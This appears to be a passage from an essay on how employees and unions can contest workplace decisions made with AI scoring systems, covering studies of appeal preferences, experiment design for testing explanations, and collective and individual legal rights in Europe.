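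Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information in a challenge. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to question the model and how it was developed. The researchers suggest giving different people different amounts of detail. This would suit an employer whose staff vary in expertise, but the best-informed employees would have the strongest grounds for a challenge unless the others had expert help.

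Most participants preferred a human reviewer, ideally one who would listen and who understood AI. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions on their behalf. They objected to having to prove their innocence after the system made a mistake, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One proposed that the city's own staff contest the AI's findings before sending any letters.

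Choice experiments have produced similar findings. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and other colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in reviewer, method and length. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso theorised that people prefer human reviewers because they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. They found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

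This explanation makes the preference a weaker guide to designing appeals. Employees want a reviewer they can influence whether their score is wrong or correct, but only those with a wrong score should succeed. People's ratings also miss some differences that matter. In Yurrita's earlier experiment on a refused loan, participants rated a reassessment by the same process about as fair as a new decision by someone else. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, concludes from that experiment that traditional appeals need rethinking for decisions made with AI.

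The choice experiment concerned admissions, and the interviews concerned a city's enforcement of housing rules. Employees might accept a slower review if it were thorough enough to save their job, and they might care more about the reviewer's independence, since an employer's own HR department normally hears the appeal. They would also have to keep working with the people they had accused of a mistake, which homeowners and students rarely have to do.

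### Whether explanations lead to better appeals

The experiments described so far measured opinions, choices between imaginary procedures, or decisions about other people. None measured whether explanations change how many people appeal against a real decision at work, what evidence they submit or how many succeed. The Amsterdam cases don't show these effects either, because Uber did not supply the relevant explanation.

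An employer could test whether explanations help people contest decisions by explaining a random half of them, but the number of appeals alone would be misleading. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 promotions, 100 of them because of wrong scores. Without explanations, 50 employees appeal, five of whom have wrong scores. With good explanations, 40 appeal, 20 of whom have wrong scores, because more of the employees with wrong scores find the error and most of those with correct scores see no point in appealing. With a vague but soothing letter, 40 might also appeal, only four of whom have wrong scores. Appeals fall by a fifth in both cases, but a competent reviewer would correct 20 decisions with the good explanations and four with the vague letter.

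Such a study would also need to check the quality of the reviews. If reviewers always defer to the score, even an excellent explanation would appear to have no effect on outcomes. The experiment could vary the reviewer as well as the explanation, sending some appeals to the original manager and others to an independent reviewer who can consider evidence outside the system.

### The case for collective challenges

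Unions and other organisations can help at several of the six steps. They can tell members that a system exists, pay for experts, and file complaints in their own name, which reduces the fear of retaliation. In the housing study, applicants who managed to contest a refusal had help from intermediaries, who reassured them, prepared their appeals and made sure officials responded. American applicants often didn't know whom to call, whereas NGO workers in rural India went door to door. An employer could offer to refer every dismissed worker to an adviser, instead of printing a telephone number at the end of the dismissal letter.

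Pooling data can also reveal errors that one person would attribute to bad luck. Suppose 30 employees compare their own records with what the promotion system holds, and 12 find projects missing, all from the same office. The likely cause is a fault in how that office's data reach the system. The company would have good reason to recheck the records of everyone there, including people who never complained. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to join the comparison, so the company could not conclude from the 12 cases that 40% of all scores were wrong. An outside auditor with access to every record could find the true rate.

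Yurrita's participants made a similar distinction. They wanted to resolve their own cases individually, but thought contesting the system itself would be more feasible as a group. One said they would not immediately try to discredit the AI if they were the only person who had received the letter, but might form a consortium if others had received it too.

In Europe, the law gives workers several ways to act collectively. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, much as the French drivers did. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The council can therefore ask for a proper appeal procedure, or object to counting sick leave, before the system scores anyone. Settling these issues early takes less work than correcting decisions later, when the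 post may already be filled.

### Why individuals still need a right of their own

Collective challenges work best when many people share a problem. If the system missed only one employee's projects because someone had misspelled her name, a union or an auditor would have no pattern to find. She is the person most likely to notice the error, and she needs to be able to see her record and have it corrected whether or not anyone else is interested.

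A worker who contests a decision may have interests that conflict with those of her colleagues. If she was passed over for a post, her union may represent both her and the person who got it. The union may also prefer to spend its money on a rule that affects 500 members rather than on her case. Rejected applicants seldom have a union at the company, and they usually don't know who else applied. A group can settle for money or a change in the system when one member wants her job back.

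Contesting a decision can also take too long to help an employee who receives a new score every year. The French drivers' complaint took about six years to produce the 2026 fine, and Uber's appeal will add to that. In *Why Black Box AI Performance Reviews Undermine Procedural Justice Over Time*, Mim and Taer (2026) argue that employees who repeatedly receive ratings they cannot understand or contest go from doubting individual ratings to seeing the whole procedure as unfair. They present no data, but if they are right, a company may see fewer appeals over time because its staff have given up.

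Most collective challenges also depend on individual rights. The organisations behind the Amsterdam cases relied on each driver's right to request their personal data, and the French complaint began with drivers reporting what had happened to them. Where workers have no such right, a union has much less data to pool. In the promotion case, a union representative could collect the records of everyone who missed promotion, find out which office's projects were missing, and then use the employee's right to a correction to get her score changed to 70.
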